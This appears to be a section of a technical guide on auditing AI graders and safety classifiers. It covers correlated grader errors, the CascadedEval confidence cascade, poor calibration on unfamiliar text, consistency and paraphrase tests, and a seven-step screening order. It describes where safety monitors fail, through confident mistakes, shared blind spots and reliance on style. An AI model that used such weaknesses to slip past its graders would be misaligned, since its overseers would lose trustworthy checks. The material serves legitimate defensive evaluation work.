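JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four graders judged correctly. That is about 35% of the balanced set, compared with the 24% that would qualify if four graders with 55% accuracy made independent errors. An auditor choosing a second grader could test candidates on JudgeStressTest. A candidate that scores far below its usual accuracy probably makes the same mistakes as those four. Even a perfect grader would lose some points, because outputs with wrong human labels are more likely to end up in the set.

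### CascadedEval

Huang and colleagues use a grader's confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion. Their method, CascadedEval, computes the entropy of the grader's next-token probabilities as it writes its verdict. Low entropy means most of the probability is on a few tokens, so the grader is confident. The method averages this entropy over the verdict, then subtracts the entropy of the same model before fine-tuning.

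Subtracting the original model's entropy from the grader's is meant to isolate the confidence that comes from training as a grader. Suppose that on one reply the grader's entropy is 0.29 and the original model's is 0.35, a difference of −0.06. On another reply they are 0.45 and 1.00, a difference of −0.55. The second verdict counts as more confident, although the grader's entropy is higher, because fine-tuning reduced the uncertainty much more. CascadedEval keeps the more confident half of the verdicts and sends the other half to GPT-4.

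| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | JudgeLM-7B on its confident half | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (safer of two answers) | 82.8% | 91.6% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM | 68.2% | 79.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J | 45.3% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% |

Averaged over the four tests, the cascade scored 77.5% with half the GPT-4 fees, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. That saving doesn't account for the cost of running JudgeLM and its original model. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so choosing the half by confidence accounts for about 3 of the 8 points gained over JudgeLM alone. The subtraction seems to matter little, since plain entropy picked out a confident half with about the same accuracy.

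JudgeLM's confident verdicts were right 88.7% of the time on its own test and 56.3% on Auto-J's. GPT-4 also did badly on Auto-J's test, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop. CascadedEval still keeps half the verdicts on both tests because it only ranks them against each other, and it would do the same in an audit even if every reply were unfamiliar to the small grader.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar text

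A fixed confidence threshold works only if high confidence means high accuracy on the audited replies. A linear grader's formula doesn't ensure this, because the score depends on a reply's distance from the boundary between flagged and unflagged replies, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. An unfamiliar reply can lie far on the wrong side and score 0.99 or 0.01. A cascade would then accept the wrong verdict, as Microsoft's may have done with stage directions.

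Recent measurements confirm that safety classifiers are poorly calibrated on new data. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on benchmarks outside their training data. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate, had an expected calibration error of 0.138 and made many of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence. The paper cites earlier work by Hongfu Liu and colleagues, who found that classifiers were overconfident when they graded attacked models or replies from a different model.

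Lek and colleagues' own classifier had a lower error, 0.088. It estimates how probable the text would be under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", then compares the two. This makes it less able to rely on one alarming phrase, although the two classifiers also differ in their training data.

A second model that predicts whether the first is right doesn't solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on 13 unfamiliar datasets, and the best combination still had a calibration error of 0.206.

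According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast classifiers, calibration deteriorates faster than accuracy when the data change. A change in prevalence alone can have a large effect. If half the calibration data were cases and only 5% of the audited replies are, a score of 0.9 really means a 32% chance:

odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.47, and 0.47 / 1.47 = 32%.

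This correction needs no labels, but it requires knowing the prevalence, which is usually what the audit is meant to measure. It also fails if the replies themselves have changed. The survey cites evidence that 50 labels from the new data can restore most of the lost calibration. At a prevalence of 1%, though, a random sample of 50 replies has a 61% chance of containing no cases.

An auditor can check a cascade's confidence threshold by sending the stronger grader a random sample of the small classifier's confident verdicts along with the uncertain ones. If the two graders' verdicts often differ on that sample, the auditor should not rely on the threshold.

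### Repeating and rewording

If a grader gives different verdicts on two runs over the same reply, one of them is wrong. A grader that changes its verdict on 10% of replies therefore has an error rate of at least 5%, averaged over the two runs. Repeating a run can also reveal that a company has changed the model behind its service. But a frozen grader repeats its errors, so perfect repeatability doesn't measure its accuracy.

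Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the difference between consistency and reliability in two small prompted graders. The graders scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people rated the same answers.

| Grader | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
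| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable grader was less accurate. Human ratings correlated with each other at 0.967, so disagreement among people can't explain the graders' low accuracy. The two graders correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. All the answers came from one very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to modern chatbots.

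A harder test is to change something that should not affect the verdict. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its choice on 32% of items. This means its average error rate over the two orders was at least 16%, but the model was wrong on about 54% of the items. A grader can therefore have a low rate of contradictions and a very high error rate. The strongest grader on one of the study's four datasets still changed its choice on 14.7% of items.

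For single replies, an auditor can use paraphrases or the restyled versions described earlier. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed the scores of safety classifiers, especially small ones. A person should check some of the rewrites, since a paraphrase that changes the meaning may deserve a different verdict.

### Screening with known answers

Some texts have an obvious correct label. "How to kill a mosquito" is a harmless question, so any classifier that flags it as unsafe is wrong. Lek and colleagues tested classifiers on a collection of such prompts and found that Llama Guard 3 was right on 94.8% of them, while the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian was right on only 27.9%. An auditor can write similar examples for other criteria. For instance, a classifier that looks for claims of emotion should not flag "I'm happy to help."

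*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks to choose models to grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Three open models and two commercial ones each scored 1,200 answers on seven criteria. The first check counted missing and invalid scores. Gemma 4 left out 137 of its 8,400 scores, mostly on longer prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer in four of the six sets full marks for following instructions.

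Another check came from 35 answers that had accidentally run on until they reached the length limit. Nearly all of them ended in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. Four graders gave these answers much lower scores for relevance. The fifth, Granite 4.2, gave them 0.98 on average, compared with 0.99 for normal answers from the same models.

The next check compared the open graders with the commercial ones. Two of the three open graders passed on six of the seven criteria, because their correlation with the commercial graders was not clearly lower than the commercial graders' correlation with each other. But that standard was low, since the two commercial graders correlated at just 0.34 on safety. DeShong and colleagues also warn that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two graders are equivalent.

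In the comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 39 answers for invented facts. It may have been over-flagging or caught errors that the other four graders missed. No dental expert has graded the answers, so it is unclear which.

### The order of the checks

An auditor should start with the checks whose failures would distort the later ones. For example, a grader that gives almost everything full marks can match another lenient grader's scores without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A fine-tuned control like the one in the third step showed that burnssa's early scorer was detecting fine-tuning.

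| Step | Check | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count missing, invalid and constant scores | Broken prompts, unreadable verdicts | Valid scores that are wrong |
| 2 | Grade the same outputs twice | Random verdicts, changes to a commercial model | Repeatable errors |
| 3 | Grade garbled text, harmless look-alikes and a benign fine-tuned model | Gross over-flagging, missed nonsense, detection of fine-tuning | Errors on kinds of output not included |
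| 4 | Reword outputs and reverse the criterion | Reliance on style, indifference to the criterion | Errors that survive rewording |
| 5 | Compare with graders that have different teachers | Errors that the graders don't share | Shared errors |
| 6 | Send random confident verdicts to a stronger grader | Overconfidence on unfamiliar text | Errors that the stronger grader also makes |
| 7 | Have people label some disputed and some unanimous outputs | Errors that all the graders share | Rare errors, if the sample is small |

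Most of the early steps need little more than computing time. A grader that fails one of the first four needs repair before the auditor compares it with others. In the last step, labeling even a few of the outputs that received unanimous verdicts can be worthwhile. If those verdicts were wrong as often as in Kohli's panel, labeling 50 of the outputs at random would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one mistake.
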